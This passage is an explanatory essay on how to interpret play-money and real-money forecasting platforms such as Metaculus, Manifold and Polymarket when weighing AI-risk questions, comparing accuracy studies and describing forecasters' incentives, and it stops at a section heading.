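# How much weight play-money forecasts deserve in decisions about AI risk

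## What these platforms are and what their numbers mean

An online forecasting platform collects many people's predictions of the same event and publishes one combined figure, which changes as they revise their views. Some of these platforms are markets, where people buy and sell shares that pay out if the event happens. Others ask each person for a probability and score it for accuracy. Both kinds host questions about artificial intelligence, such as when a system with general abilities will arrive, who will build it, and whether humanity will survive it. Most participants risk little or no money of their own.

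Officials and company policy staff usually see such figures secondhand, in a memo or a slide. In early December 2026, the estimate on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters. A few weeks earlier, Metaculus listed a 1% chance, from 168 forecasters, that humans will be extinct five years after general AI arrives. Someone might propose having a licensing regime in force by the end of 2029 because general AI is due in 2030, or removing extinction from the risk register because 1% is close to zero. Both proposals would misread the numbers even if the forecasters were excellent.

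### Stated probabilities: Metaculus

Metaculus, which the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started about a decade ago, is a prediction poll rather than a market. Forecasters give a probability on yes-or-no questions and spread probability over a range of dates on "when" questions, and they can change their answers until the question closes. Metaculus publishes the median of these forecasts, weighted toward recent ones, as the Community Prediction. It excludes bots' forecasts by default, and it hides the figure for a while after a question opens so that the first few answers do not anchor the rest.

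Metaculus has no currency, though people often call it a "play money" platform. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists what its forecasters get instead: yearly accuracy leaderboards, tournaments with cash prizes or medals, and the satisfaction of being right.

A median of 15 April 2030 means that forecasters put half their probability before that day and half after it, and the probability is spread over many years. In late October 2026, when the median was 8 November 2030, the range shown beside it ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Metaculus marks the 25th and 75th percentiles on such questions, so forecasters saw roughly one chance in four that general AI would arrive before that range and one in four that it would arrive after it. On those figures, a licensing regime that starts at the end of 2029 would have about a two-in-five chance of coming too late. The question page also has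 a cumulative view, which gives the chance of arrival by any chosen date, and decision-makers nearly always need that number rather than the median.

The median also changes over time. Anthony (2020), a Metaculus user, opened the question in January 2020. In late October 2025, the median was June 2033. It is now about three years earlier, and nearly seven months of that shift came in the last few weeks. A briefing that quotes the median should give the date it was retrieved.

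Another weakness of the 1% figure for extinction is that it is a median, so it doesn't reflect how far the minority's forecasts are from it. If 100 of the 168 forecasters said 1% and the other 68 said 20%, the median would be 1% and the mean nearly 9%. Metaculus chose an aggregate that is fairly insensitive to outliers, which is sensible for most questions. But a risk manager assessing a possible catastrophe would want to know about a large, worried minority, and the headline figure can hide it completely. The 1% is also conditional on general AI arriving, whenever that is, and covers only the first five years afterward.

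Until November 2024 Metaculus maintained a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which weighted forecasters by past performance. Readers lost little accuracy when Metaculus retired it. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score (a measure of error, so lower is better) was 0.107, against 0.108 for the Community Prediction.

### Play money: Manifold and Hypermind

Manifold, which opened in 2021, is a market that uses a currency called mana, which users cannot exchange for cash. Each new user receives 1,000 mana. A YES share pays 1 mana if the market resolves YES and nothing otherwise. If a market on an AI treaty stands at 50% and a trader thinks 60% is right, each share costs about 0.5 mana and is worth 0.6 mana in expectation by the trader's estimate, so the trader buys. Manifold fills the order first from limit orders, which are other users' standing offers to trade at a set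 price, and then from an automated market maker, a formula that always offers to trade and raises the price with every share it sells. The purchase raises the displayed probability. Anyone who thinks it is now too high can buy NO shares, which lowers it.

Anyone can write a question on Manifold, and whoever writes it also settles it; moderators overturn the result only in exceptional cases. A trader's influence depends on mana, which users can get in many ways besides trading well. They can buy it with dollars, earn up to 25 a day for a streak of daily predictions, or borrow against their open positions. They also receive 1,000 for referring a new user, which is as much as a new user starts with.

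Hypermind descends from NewsFutures, a company that Émile Servan-Schreiber and Maurice Balick founded in 2000, and has run its present markets since May 2014. Its rules, described in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), are stricter. Everyone starts with the same amount of play money and gets no refills, so people who trade badly run down their balance and lose influence over the price. Once a year Hypermind divides a few thousand euro among its most successful traders, with larger shares for larger play-money profits. Over twelve years and 1,141 resolved markets, traders made close to a million trades for prizes totalling 72,000 euro, or about 63 euro a market. Elections and geopolitics make up 70% of those markets and economics another 21%. Science, technology and health account for only 4%, so a good record on Hypermind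 is mostly evidence of accuracy on subjects other than AI.

Manifold is much broader and looser. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports that it had around 10,000 active users in December 2023 and well over 2,000 markets in August 2024, when Polymarket had 504 and Kalshi 312.

For about half a year, Manifold also ran cash markets. In its 2024 memo *Why pivot*, the company conceded that it was not working as a business and argued that real money could save it. By September 2024 it was running two markets on selected questions, one in mana and one in "sweepcash", which winners could redeem for dollars. According to Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ*, the question's creator settled the mana market while staff settled the cash one, and staff gave priority to unambiguous questions with early resolution dates. A question about general AI in the 2030s was therefore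 a poor candidate for a cash market.

The experiment ended in February and March 2025. Manifold stopped issuing new sweepcash but let markets closing by 3 March finish. In a letter to investors that month, Manifold's chief executive said that looser federal regulation had strengthened rivals such as Kalshi and that usage had fallen short. The company, by then a team of three, would return to mana and try to become the leading platform for AI forecasting. *Manifold Markets Review*, by Osieczanek, found that the site still ran on mana in November 2026, and that mana could leave it only as donations to approved charities. Anyone who cites a Manifold price from the winter of 2024–25 should check whether it came from the mana market or the sweepcash market.

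### Cash: Polymarket and Kalshi

Polymarket, which dates from 2020, and Kalshi, which launched in 2021, let traders stake and withdraw real money. Buyers name one price and sellers a higher one, and readers usually take the midpoint as the probability (Asterisk, 2026). If the best bid is 4 cents and the best offer is 10 cents, the headline probability is 7%, even though traders disagree considerably about the price.

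Kalshi and Polymarket took 93% of prediction-market volume in August 2026, according to The Defiant's *Two Prediction Markets Shut Down Hours Apart*. Kalshi told the press in May that institutional trading on its exchange had grown by 800% in six months (Fortune, 2026). Very little of the money on either platform bears on AI risk. Asterisk found that roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume comes from sports, and over 80% of Polymarket's from sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections. The platforms trade billions of dollars a month, but Asterisk found only dozens of AI markets, with $25 million in volume, on questions such as which laboratory will have the top model on a given date. It judged these markets too poor to help anyone make a decision.

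An official rarely has to choose between a play-money forecast and a cash forecast for the same question. The forecasts available on the arrival of general AI, and especially on extinction, will mostly come from Metaculus or Manifold.

### When a price can stand for a probability

The argument for reading a price as a probability rests on traders' incentives. If a share costs 0.30 and pays 1 if an event happens, a trader who believes the event has a 40% chance expects to gain 0.10 per share. Rasooly and Rozzi prove that in such a market even a cautious trader will buy some YES shares when their belief is above the price, buy NO shares when it is below, and hold nothing only when the two match. These trades move the price until those who still disagree with it don't want to stake any more. The resulting price is a compromise among traders' beliefs, with more weight on those who have more money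 or are more willing to take risks.

The price may still be wrong. In a simulation by the economists Rasooly and Rozzi, eleven traders have equal budgets and beliefs spaced evenly from 0% to 100%, and the price settles at 50%. An outsider then buys enough to raise it to 55%, and the traders reverse only about 40% of the increase. Rasooly and Rozzi also ran an experiment on Manifold, where they randomly assigned 817 markets to have their price raised five points, lowered five points or left alone. They could still see the effect sixty days later.

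A price is a weak guide when few people trade, because it may reflect one person's purchase. It is also weak when traders have little reason to bet, such as when the payout is decades away or nobody would be alive to collect it. Strictly, the price estimates the chance that the market will resolve YES under its written rules (the resolution criteria), and on Manifold the person who wrote the question usually decides whether those rules have been met.

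Manifold prices also tend to start too high. In *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, they were about 8 percentage points too high early in a market's life, 6 points too high at the midpoint and 1 point too high near resolution. The price in a new Manifold market on a distant AI disaster is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

Metaculus needs a different safeguard because its forecasters could enter any probability they liked. It uses a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state their true beliefs. Some natural-looking formulas don't do this, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows with the example of a die. If the score were simply the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened, someone who correctly put the chance of a six at about 17% would average 0.72 over many rolls, while someone who said 5% would average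 0.80. That formula would reward exaggeration. Metaculus instead uses the logarithm of that probability, so a 17% forecast averages −0.45, better than −0.54 for a 5% forecast and roughly −0.5 for a 30% one. The 5% forecast loses its advantage because it scores very badly on the one roll in six that comes up six.

### Calibration, and why it is not enough

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Metaculus claims that its Community Prediction is well calibrated. Calibration is valuable, but a forecaster who knows almost nothing can still be well calibrated, so a well-calibrated forecast can be useless.

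Suppose five state legislatures are each considering an AI bill, and one of the five bills passes. Ana knows only the base rate, which is how often similar bills have become law. That rate is one in five, so she gives each bill a 20% chance. Ben has read the committee schedules.

| Bill | Passed? | Ana | Ana's squared error | Ben | Ben's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 |
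| 2 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| 3 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 4 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 5 | Yes | 20% | 0.64 | 70% | 0.09 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | **0.16** | | **0.023** |

Ana's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since one in five of the bills Ana put at 20% passed, but nobody could use them to decide which state to prepare for. The Brier score reflects this weakness, which calibration misses. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25.

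A skill score turns this into a share: one minus the forecaster's Brier score divided by that of some simple baseline. Everything then hangs on the baseline. Against someone who always says 50%, Ana has a skill score of 36%, which looks respectable. Against the base rate Ana has none at all, and Ben has 86%. (Five questions are far too few to establish anyone's calibration, Ben's included. For the same reason a single forecast, such as the 1% for extinction, is neither well nor badly calibrated by itself.)

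Published scores can mislead even a careful reader. Servan-Schreiber reports a Brier score of 0.249 for twelve years of Hypermind's two-outcome markets, but adds the squared errors on both outcomes, which doubles the usual figure. On the usual scale, Hypermind's score is about 0.125, half the 0.25 for always saying 50%, which gives the skill score of 50% that the company publishes. Metaculus' score of 0.108 doesn't show that it is the better site, because its forecasters answered different questions.

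That 50% measures skill only against a coin. Servan-Schreiber also scores an imaginary forecaster who is always certain of "no", to rule out the possibility that Hypermind's traders were just betting on nothing happening. That forecaster does far worse than the coin, but it is a weak benchmark because the Brier score penalizes misplaced certainty so heavily. The base rate is a fairer one. Of the markets with plain yes-or-no outcomes, 62% resolved "no", so a forecaster who said 38% every time would have scored about 0.47 on Hypermind's doubled scale. Hypermind scored 0.222 on those same markets, so its skill against the base rate was about 53%. This shows that its traders knew something about the individual questions beyond how often such questions resolve "yes".

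## Whether real money makes forecasts more accurate

Hypermind's traders beat the base rate without staking their own money, but they might have done better still with cash at risk. Many economists would expect them to, because people who can lose money have a reason to research a question, and to stay out of it if they know nothing. But traders on a cash exchange can also move prices because they earn a large salary or inherited a fortune, whereas traders on a play-money site mostly build up their balances by forecasting well. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger. To find out, researchers need real-money and play-money forecasts of the same events, made at the same time, and few have collected them.

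### Football games

*Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) was an early comparison of real-money and play-money forecasts. Over fourteen weeks in 2003, the researchers recorded the price of the last trade before noon on game day for 208 American football games. They used TradeSports, an Irish exchange where people bet cash, and NewsFutures, the play-money site from which Hypermind descends. About 100 people traded a typical game on NewsFutures, while TradeSports averaged $7,530 in trades per contract. NewsFutures users could not lose money, but those with the most play money could bid for monthly prizes worth a few hundred dollars. Servan-Schreiber ran NewsFutures at the time, so the company stood to gain from a good result for play money.

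TradeSports, which used real money, and NewsFutures, which used play money, were about equally accurate. On average, TradeSports gave the losing team a probability of 0.439, and NewsFutures gave it a slightly better 0.436. Both had a Brier score of 0.219.

A tie is informative only if 208 games were enough to reveal a difference. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues report a standard error of 0.016 for the gap between the two markets, which is roughly how far chance alone would move it. With a standard error that size, the true gap would have to be about 0.045 for researchers to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. The team also entered both markets in an online contest against 1,947 people. The simple average of those football fans' forecasts had an error of 0.443, and the markets beat it by only 0.004 and 0.007. If 0.016 were the right standard error, real money could have affected accuracy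 several times as much as using a market instead of a simple average, and the researchers could easily have missed it.

But the standard error of 0.016 is too large, because it was calculated as if the two sites had forecast separate sets of games. They forecast the same games, so an upset increased both sites' errors. Only the difference between their prices matters here. It averaged 3.4 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2.8, which implies a standard error of about 0.003.

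A randomization test in the same paper supports the smaller standard error, 0.003. The researchers randomly swapped the two sites' forecasts 10,000 times, and the shuffled gap was smaller than the real one 62% of the time. A standard error of 0.003 would give about that percentage, while 0.016 would give about 15%. The test was also sensitive enough to give 97.7% confidence that NewsFutures had beaten the contestants' average, a lead of only 0.007.

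The tie is therefore better evidence than its published error suggests. It is still consistent with a real-money advantage of perhaps 0.003 or 0.004, about half of NewsFutures' lead over the contestants. On Brier scores the advantage could be larger, about 0.005, compared with a NewsFutures lead of 0.008. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues also fitted a regression that gave the two sites' prices almost equal weight, 0.50 and 0.51, and interpreted this as a sign of equal accuracy. The standard errors on those weights were above 0.7, so almost any other split would also have fitted the data.

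The researchers warn that the choice of football may explain the tie. Bookmakers post odds and newspapers report every injury, so play-money traders on NewsFutures could forecast well with little research. The games were also hard to predict. A score of 0.219 is only 12% better than saying 50% every time, so neither site had much room to outperform the other.

### Events other than sports

Outside sports, the evidence tends to favor real money. In *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?*, Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi count two studies that found real-money markets more accurate and one football study that found no difference. One of the two, by Rosenbloom and Notz (2006), found a significant real-money advantage on events other than sports.

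In *Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets*, Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy (2010) compared cash and play-money contracts on a single site, iPredict. They used one site because different sites usually attract different people and word their questions differently. Across all 44,169 trades they studied, play money was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. When they compared only contracts on identical events, real money was significantly more accurate.

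Both findings can be true. Suppose play-money users trade mostly on near-certainties and cash traders mostly on close races. Play money would then have the smaller average error even if cash prices were more accurate on every event that both groups traded. The comparison on identical events avoids this problem, so it deserves more weight. But many of its trades concerned the same events, so there were far fewer than 44,169 independent tests. A statistically significant advantage can also be too small to change a decision.

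AI questions are more like these events than like football. No bookmaker sets odds on whether a legislature will pass a licensing bill or when a laboratory will finish training its next model. Forecasting these things well requires searching for information, and the chance of a cash profit may persuade more people to do it. But this incentive only helps where enough people trade, and few people trade on AI for cash.

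Strijbis and colleagues also ran their own cash market on geopolitical events in 2023 and 2024. They compared it with Metaculus and with Good Judgment Open, another prediction poll, on 24 forecasts that were the same or nearly the same. The market did better, with a Brier score of 0.046 against the polls' 0.073, but almost nine-tenths of the gap comes from six forecasts about Argentina's 2023 presidential race. Javier Milei won that race, and the market had given him a better chance than Good Judgment Open had before both rounds. On the other 18 forecasts, the market scored 0.018 and the polls 0.022.

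Participants in that market also didn't risk their own money. Strijbis and colleagues gave each participant 10 euro to trade with in each of three rounds, and the average payout was between 11 and 12 euro. The best trader in each round won between 116 and 198 euro. This arrangement is closer to Hypermind's prizes than to betting on Polymarket.

### Hypermind against Polymarket and Kalshi

Servan-Schreiber claims in a 2026 report that Hypermind is as accurate as the two largest cash exchanges. The comparison uses scores for 259 Polymarket markets and 183 Kalshi markets from Brier.fyi, an independent website that tracks forecasting accuracy. Each score uses the price halfway through the market's life.

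| Platform | Markets | Brier score | Brier score if topics matched Hypermind's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 1,141 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Polymarket | 259 | 0.165 | 0.155 |
| Kalshi | 183 | 0.199 | 0.151 |

Hypermind had the best score of the three platforms, but they asked different questions in different years, so Servan-Schreiber concludes only that their accuracy is very likely in the same range. Adjusting for topic removes the effect of Kalshi's sports markets, on which it scored worst, but not differences in difficulty within a topic. For example, a platform that asks about elections with clear favorites will score better than one that asks about close ones. Hypermind's average also includes a separate yes-or-no question for each candidate in a crowded race, so every hopeless candidate adds an easy forecast.

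Servan-Schreiber runs Hypermind, which is a reason to want independent confirmation. Since Hypermind's best traders win cash, its record suggests that small prizes can be enough to get good forecasts, but it can't show that people forecast equally well without prizes.

The three are closer on calibration. Halfway through a market's life, the average gap between prices and outcomes was 1.8 percentage points on Hypermind, 2.0 on Polymarket and 1.6 on Kalshi. Kalshi's figure is weaker evidence of forecasting skill, since 88% of its 347,373 markets were priced between 45% and 50%. Most of those were short-term contracts designed to be close to coin flips, and it takes little skill to be well calibrated on such contracts.

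Brier.fyi also offers a fairer test. In *Calibration City*, its creator, wasabipesto, linked 931 markets to others on the same question to grade each platform against its rivals. No platform did best on every topic. Kalshi led overall by a few percent, and both cash exchanges did well on sports, but Metaculus did best on science. The science result is the most encouraging of these for anyone who relies on unpaid forecasts about AI, although science covers much more than AI. Manifold did worse. Austin Chen, one of its founders, gave the project $5,000 and complained about how low Manifold ranked.

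In 2025, an undergraduate set out to compare the accuracy of Manifold and Polymarket on at least 150 pairs of markets with identical resolution criteria, using prices from one week before resolution. The student opened a Manifold market about the result, which was still open in September 2025, with no result posted. Traders gave a 55% chance that Polymarket would prove significantly more accurate.

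Such a comparison can easily go wrong. In the student's early data, one group of apparent Manifold errors arose because the student had paired a market on the Federal Reserve's November 2024 decision with one on its November 2023 decision. Other errors were real. A few Manifold markets, including one on SpaceX launches, had attracted so little attention that their prices stayed wrong for some time.

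### Two elections with opposite results

People on both sides of the argument cite American elections. In the 2022 midterms, the unpaid platforms were more accurate than the cash markets. firstsigma's *What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts?* scored forecasts made the day before the election and ranked Metaculus first, the polling site FiveThirtyEight second and Manifold third, ahead of the cash markets Polymarket and PredictIt. arpitrage's *Loss for Prediction Markets in the Election* also put Metaculus first, with Manifold slightly ahead of FiveThirtyEight.

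In 2024, the order reversed and the cash markets did better. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced*, they gave Donald Trump about a 60% chance just before the presidential election, while Metaculus and Manifold gave him about 50%. Trump won, so Polymarket's squared error was 0.16 and Metaculus's was 0.25. After the vote, the organizer of a Manifold market on which site would forecast the 2024 races better wrote that Manifold's forecasts looked good but Polymarket's looked better.

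The gap of 0.09 is far larger than anything in the football study, but it comes from one event. If Trump had lost, Polymarket's error would have been 0.36 and Metaculus' would still have been 0.25. Astral Codex Ten calculates that someone who was 90% sure beforehand that Metaculus had the better number should now be 88% sure. Someone who was undecided should favor Polymarket by only 55 to 45, because both forecasts gave Trump a good chance of winning. After five such results in a row, the undecided reader should still give a 29% chance that the forecaster who said 50% each time was right.

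Scoring dozens of separate races doesn't add much evidence either. Senate and governor races tend to move together, since the polls usually miss in the same direction across the country. As firstsigma explains, the platform that wins is often the one that best predicted how far the whole country would shift to the left or right. By firstsigma's rough estimate, it would take 10 to 50 similar elections to show a statistically significant difference between platforms.

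A steady political lean could produce both rankings without any difference in skill, because the platform that gives the winning party better odds scores higher. In 2022, cash traders expected Republicans to do better than the polls suggested, and they were wrong. In 2024, they again gave the Republican a better chance than the unpaid forecasters did, and the Republican won. Astral Codex Ten notes that Metaculus had usually been a few points more favorable to Democrats than Polymarket.

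Single traders also had a large influence in both years. On Manifold in 2022, a trader called firstsigma decided to trust FiveThirtyEight and took by far the largest position on the Democrats winning the Senate, which pulled Manifold's price toward the forecast that turned out to be better. A separate Manifold site with nearly the same trading system but different users finished last, giving Republicans a 74% chance of taking the Senate, compared with 58% on the main site. In 2024, a French trader known as Theo bet between $30 million and $75 million on Trump. Astral Codex Ten estimates that Polymarket would have given Trump about a 54% chance without those bets.

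Later studies of the 2024 presidential election disagree about which cash market did best. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, scored eight forecasters of the race every day for about a month, with lower scores meaning greater accuracy. The four cash sources with no limit on bets scored between 0.166 and 0.185, and three polling models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. PredictIt, which capped each trader at $850 per contract, scored 0.219. Crane and Strumpf see this as evidence that financial incentives make prices accurate. But all the daily scores depend on the result of one election, and none of the eight forecasters was a play-money platform.

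In *Price as Focal Point* (2026), Clinton and Huang examined more than 2,500 markets from the same election cycle and found nearly the reverse. PredictIt's prices pointed to the right outcome most often and Polymarket's least often, at 67%, although Polymarket had by far the most money. Clinton told DL News that the paper was not really about accuracy. In Clinton's view, its main finding was that exchanges priced similar contracts differently and that their daily price changes were largely unrelated. Someone who prefers real-money forecasts may therefore find several that differ.

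### When more money goes with more accuracy

If cash stakes improve forecasts, markets with more money in them should be more accurate. Asterisk tested this on Kalshi and Polymarket markets from January 2024 to March 2026, excluding those on sports, cryptocurrency prices and other subjects of little public use. Higher trading volume was associated with higher accuracy in markets that lasted 90 days or more, which made up about a quarter of the sample. In shorter markets, the relationship was not statistically significant.

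Most AI questions that matter to an official last longer than 90 days, so the positive finding is the relevant one. It doesn't prove the money caused the accuracy. Heavily traded long markets may concern subjects that newspapers cover well, which would make them easier to forecast. Volume also measures dollars rather than people, and Asterisk suggests some busy markets consist of a few traders betting thousands of dollars each. The article's author, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, now runs a company that sells AI forecasts and so has some interest in finding that the cash exchanges are overrated.

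Cash markets with little money in them have done badly at times. Crane and Strumpf found that a polling model beat Kalshi in one group of 2024 contests, 24 House districts for which Kalshi opened contracts six days before the election. The contracts drew less than $250,000 in total, or about $10,000 each. Kalshi scored 0.241 on them and FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192 (lower is better). Asterisk describes a similar problem with Kalshi's weekly COVID-19 markets in 2021, which averaged $8,000. One of them put the chance that German cases would pass a certain level at 3%, a week before the Omicron variant arrived and pushed cases past that level.

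Even large sums don't guarantee the best available forecast. Interest-rate decisions are among the most heavily traded subjects of public importance on these exchanges. Yet Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* reports that a panel of superforecasters, people chosen for their unusually accurate forecasts, beat Polymarket on central bank decisions. Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which runs the panel, so this is another result from an interested party.

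Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy found that accuracy on iPredict was related to the size of orders. Activity matters on play-money sites too. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* reports that the least predictable markets on Manifold lasted 7 to 20 days and attracted no more than 175 mana in trades. It advises readers to look for markets that run for at least 20 days and have at least 350 mana in trades. That trading threshold is low, since 350 mana is about a third of what Manifold gives each new user, and one person's bets can meet it.

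### Gaps between unpaid platforms

Some of the largest measured gaps in accuracy are between platforms that don't use real money. A bot copied questions from Metaculus to Manifold, and a Metaculus employee later compared the two sites' forecasts on 64 that had resolved. Metaculus had the better Brier score, 0.084 to Manifold's 0.107, and was more accurate on 48 of the 64 questions. The difference was statistically significant in several tests that compared the sites question by question.

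The person who ran the bot chose the 64 questions by personal preference, not at random. Many concerned the war in Ukraine, so their outcomes were related. The questions also came from Metaculus, so they suited the interests of its forecasters. Metaculus had far more forecasters on these questions than Manifold had traders, and some of the Manifold markets probably received only a handful of trades. The comparison dates from Manifold's early days, before it improved its trading system. Still, the comparison is a reason to trust Metaculus more when the two sites disagree and Manifold's market has few trades. Astral Codex Ten reports that Metaculus also beat Manifold in a forecasting contest the blog ran.

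How a platform combines its forecasts can also matter. In a tournament sponsored by the American intelligence agencies, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to either a market or a prediction poll and asked them to forecast 261 events. Neither group traded for cash. According to Strijbis and colleagues, the market was more accurate than a plain average of the poll's forecasts, but the poll was more accurate than the market when the organizers gave some forecasts more weight than others. Random assignment rules out the possibility that one method attracted better forecasters, which the comparisons between websites cannot do.

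Metaculus' success in 2022 also depended on how it weighted its forecasters' predictions. The version that ranked first was the Metaculus Prediction, since retired, which put the chance of a Republican Senate at 46%. The Community Prediction, drawn from the same forecasters, put it at 60%, slightly further from the truth than Manifold's 58%. The first-place result therefore doesn't apply to the forecast Metaculus now publishes.

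### What a tie with a cash market is worth

A play-money site can match the accuracy of a cash exchange by copying its prices. According to firstsigma, the largest share of the mana (Manifold's play money) in the site's 2022 election markets was bet either toward FiveThirtyEight's forecast or toward the prices on Polymarket and PredictIt. The resulting prices will be about as accurate as their sources, but that isn't evidence that play-money traders could have done as well by themselves. There is no busy cash market to copy for the arrival of general AI or a disaster that follows it.

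Two platforms with equal records can also disagree about the same event. TradeSports and NewsFutures were equally accurate over 208 games, even though their prices for the same game differed by 3.4 points on average. If Manifold gives an AI treaty a 30% chance and Kalshi gives it 40%, an official can't tell from their similar average scores which is closer. The official would learn more from how many people have traded in each market and whether either price depends on one large bet.

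Matching a cash market also means little when the cash market is inaccurate. Kalshi's score of 0.241 on House districts was barely better than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%, and a play-money site that matched it would have been nearly useless. The cash markets on AI are mostly about which company is ahead, so even matching them exactly would be weak evidence of how well a play-money site forecasts an AI catastrophe.

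None of these studies supports a standard correction to play-money prices, such as moving every Manifold price five points toward 50%. Real-money forecasts were more accurate than play-money forecasts on identical iPredict events, which is a reason for some extra doubt about a play-money price, especially on a subject that takes hard research. But the difference in accuracy between Metaculus and Manifold on 64 shared questions, with no cash at stake on either, suggests that the choice of platform can matter at least as much as whether its users bet real money.

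## What forecasters are rewarded for when no cash is at stake

People who forecast without staking cash usually want a high rank, a public record of accuracy, a prize, money for a charity, or paid work as a forecaster. All of these rewards encourage accuracy to some extent, but they also encourage other behavior, some of which makes the published forecast worse.

### Rank and public record

Manifold ranks its users by how much mana they earn each month and gives each a Brier score and a calibration chart. Rasooly and Rozzi quote a successful trader who called doing well on such a site "somewhat of a badge of honour". This kind of status is an incentive, but its effect depends on how the platform calculates the score.

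Forecasters who want a good average Brier score do best to avoid hard questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) works out which ones to skip. Ana, from the earlier example, has an average error of 0.16. On a question whose true probability is 40%, Ana's expected error is 0.24 even if Ana knows that probability exactly. To protect that average, Ana should skip every question with a true probability between 20% and 80%, and those are the questions on which an official most needs help.

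If the platform instead adds up points over all questions, forecasters gain by answering everything, and the quickest way to do that is to copy the crowd. One of the two authors, then among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, thought that a newcomer who copied the community median on every question could reach the top 100 within a few months. Metaculus has since changed its scoring, but copying is still easy wherever the crowd's forecast is visible. The 1,900 or so people who have forecast the arrival of general AI on Metaculus may therefore not have made 1,900 separate judgments.

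Competing for rank also gives people a reason to keep what they know to themselves. Sempere and Lawsen found that nine of the top ten Metaculus forecasters had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast. One top-ten forecaster admitted to commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes. Policy staff lose out when forecasters don't comment, because they can often do more with a forecaster's reasons than with the probability.

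### Donations to charity

Manifold let users turn mana, its play currency, into charitable donations partly because people kept asking why they should care about fake money. When it announced the program, Manifold argued that prediction markets succeed when people bet something they value. At the original rate of 100 mana to the dollar, the 1,000 mana a new user now receives would have funded a $10 donation.

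On 23 April 2024, Manifold announced that it would cut this value by a factor of ten. Users had a week to donate at the old rate, and Manifold later extended the deadline to 15 May. Rasooly and Rozzi looked at the GiveWell fund that had received the most money from Manifold users. In the week after the announcement, the number of donations to it rose more than a hundredfold and their value more than two-hundredfold.

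Many users clearly cared what their mana was worth to a charity, but the surge in donations overstates how much. Manifold had capped donations at $10,000 a month since January 2024, which may have kept the earlier figures low. It removed the cap for the changeover, according to its co-founder James Grugett, and offered loans so that users could donate mana they had invested in open markets. A deadline also led people to give away balances they had built up over months or years. Thunberg (2024), in *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week*, urged users to donate before the deadline, but also warned that the money came from a grant that might have gone to charity anyway, so donors were perhaps only choosing which charity got it.

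None of this shows that the prospect of donating made anyone forecast more carefully. Researchers would have to compare how accurately people traded before and after the cut to find out. The option to donate also favors profits that arrive soon, because a trader who wants to give this year has little reason to lock up mana in a market on AI in 2036.

### Paid work

A good record can lead to a job. Good Judgment recruits superforecasters from those who rank in the top 2% on its public site, Good Judgment Open, and have made more than 100 predictions. Metaculus has a team of hand-picked "Pro Forecasters". Manifold told investors in a 2025 letter that it planned a job board and sponsored tournaments for technology and finance firms that wanted to recruit its users.

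Of the available rewards, the prospect of being hired probably does the most to encourage sustained accuracy, because an employer can look at hundreds of forecasts. But a fixed cutoff, such as the top 2%, encourages forecasters just below it to make a few bold forecasts and those just above it to play safe. People who want to be hired soon also need questions that resolve soon.

### Whether influence has to be earned

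The best argument for play money is that traders have to earn their influence by being right. Servan-Schreiber made this argument in a 2017 comment that the economics site Econlib republished. Hypermind fits this description fairly well because it doesn't refill traders' accounts.

Manifold fits it less well. Trading mostly moves mana from one user to another, so new mana has to come from purchases or from the company. In a comment on Thunberg's post, Manifold's co-founder Austin Chen said that users held about $1.2 million worth of mana in April 2024 and that the company had printed a lot of it for bonuses and subsidies. Manifold had only ever sold about $130,000 worth. Even if users still had all the mana they had bought, roughly nine-tenths of what they held would have been free.

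Manifold gives users bonuses in mana, its play money, for streaks and referrals, regardless of how accurate their forecasts are. Free mana would do little harm if everyone received the same amount and the best traders then won it.

Purchases have accounted for a small share of all mana, but a single buyer can still matter. In a Manifold discussion titled *Mana should go out of the system to avoid inflation*, a user complained that the company had changed the price from 100 mana per dollar to 1,000 and then back to 100. At the cheaper price, $100 bought 100,000 mana, a hundred times what a new user gets. Another user joked about being one of the people with "no prediction skills" who had ended up with mana as a result.

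Luck, like money, can give forecasters more influence over prices. Suppose 1,024 newcomers start with 1,000 mana each and bet their whole balance at even odds on each of five coin flips. About 32 of them will win every time and end up with 32,000 mana each. They know no more than the other 992, but they can move prices much further until they lose the mana.

Borrowing lets traders have influence before they have earned it. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) describes a Manifold user who borrowed heavily from the site and from other users, then lost the mana betting on Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and the Canadian Conservatives. The user tried to escape the debt by getting the Canadian election market resolved incorrectly, and ended up about 5 million mana in debt. While the loans lasted, someone with a losing record had more influence on prices than thousands of new users combined.

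### When only the top scorer wins

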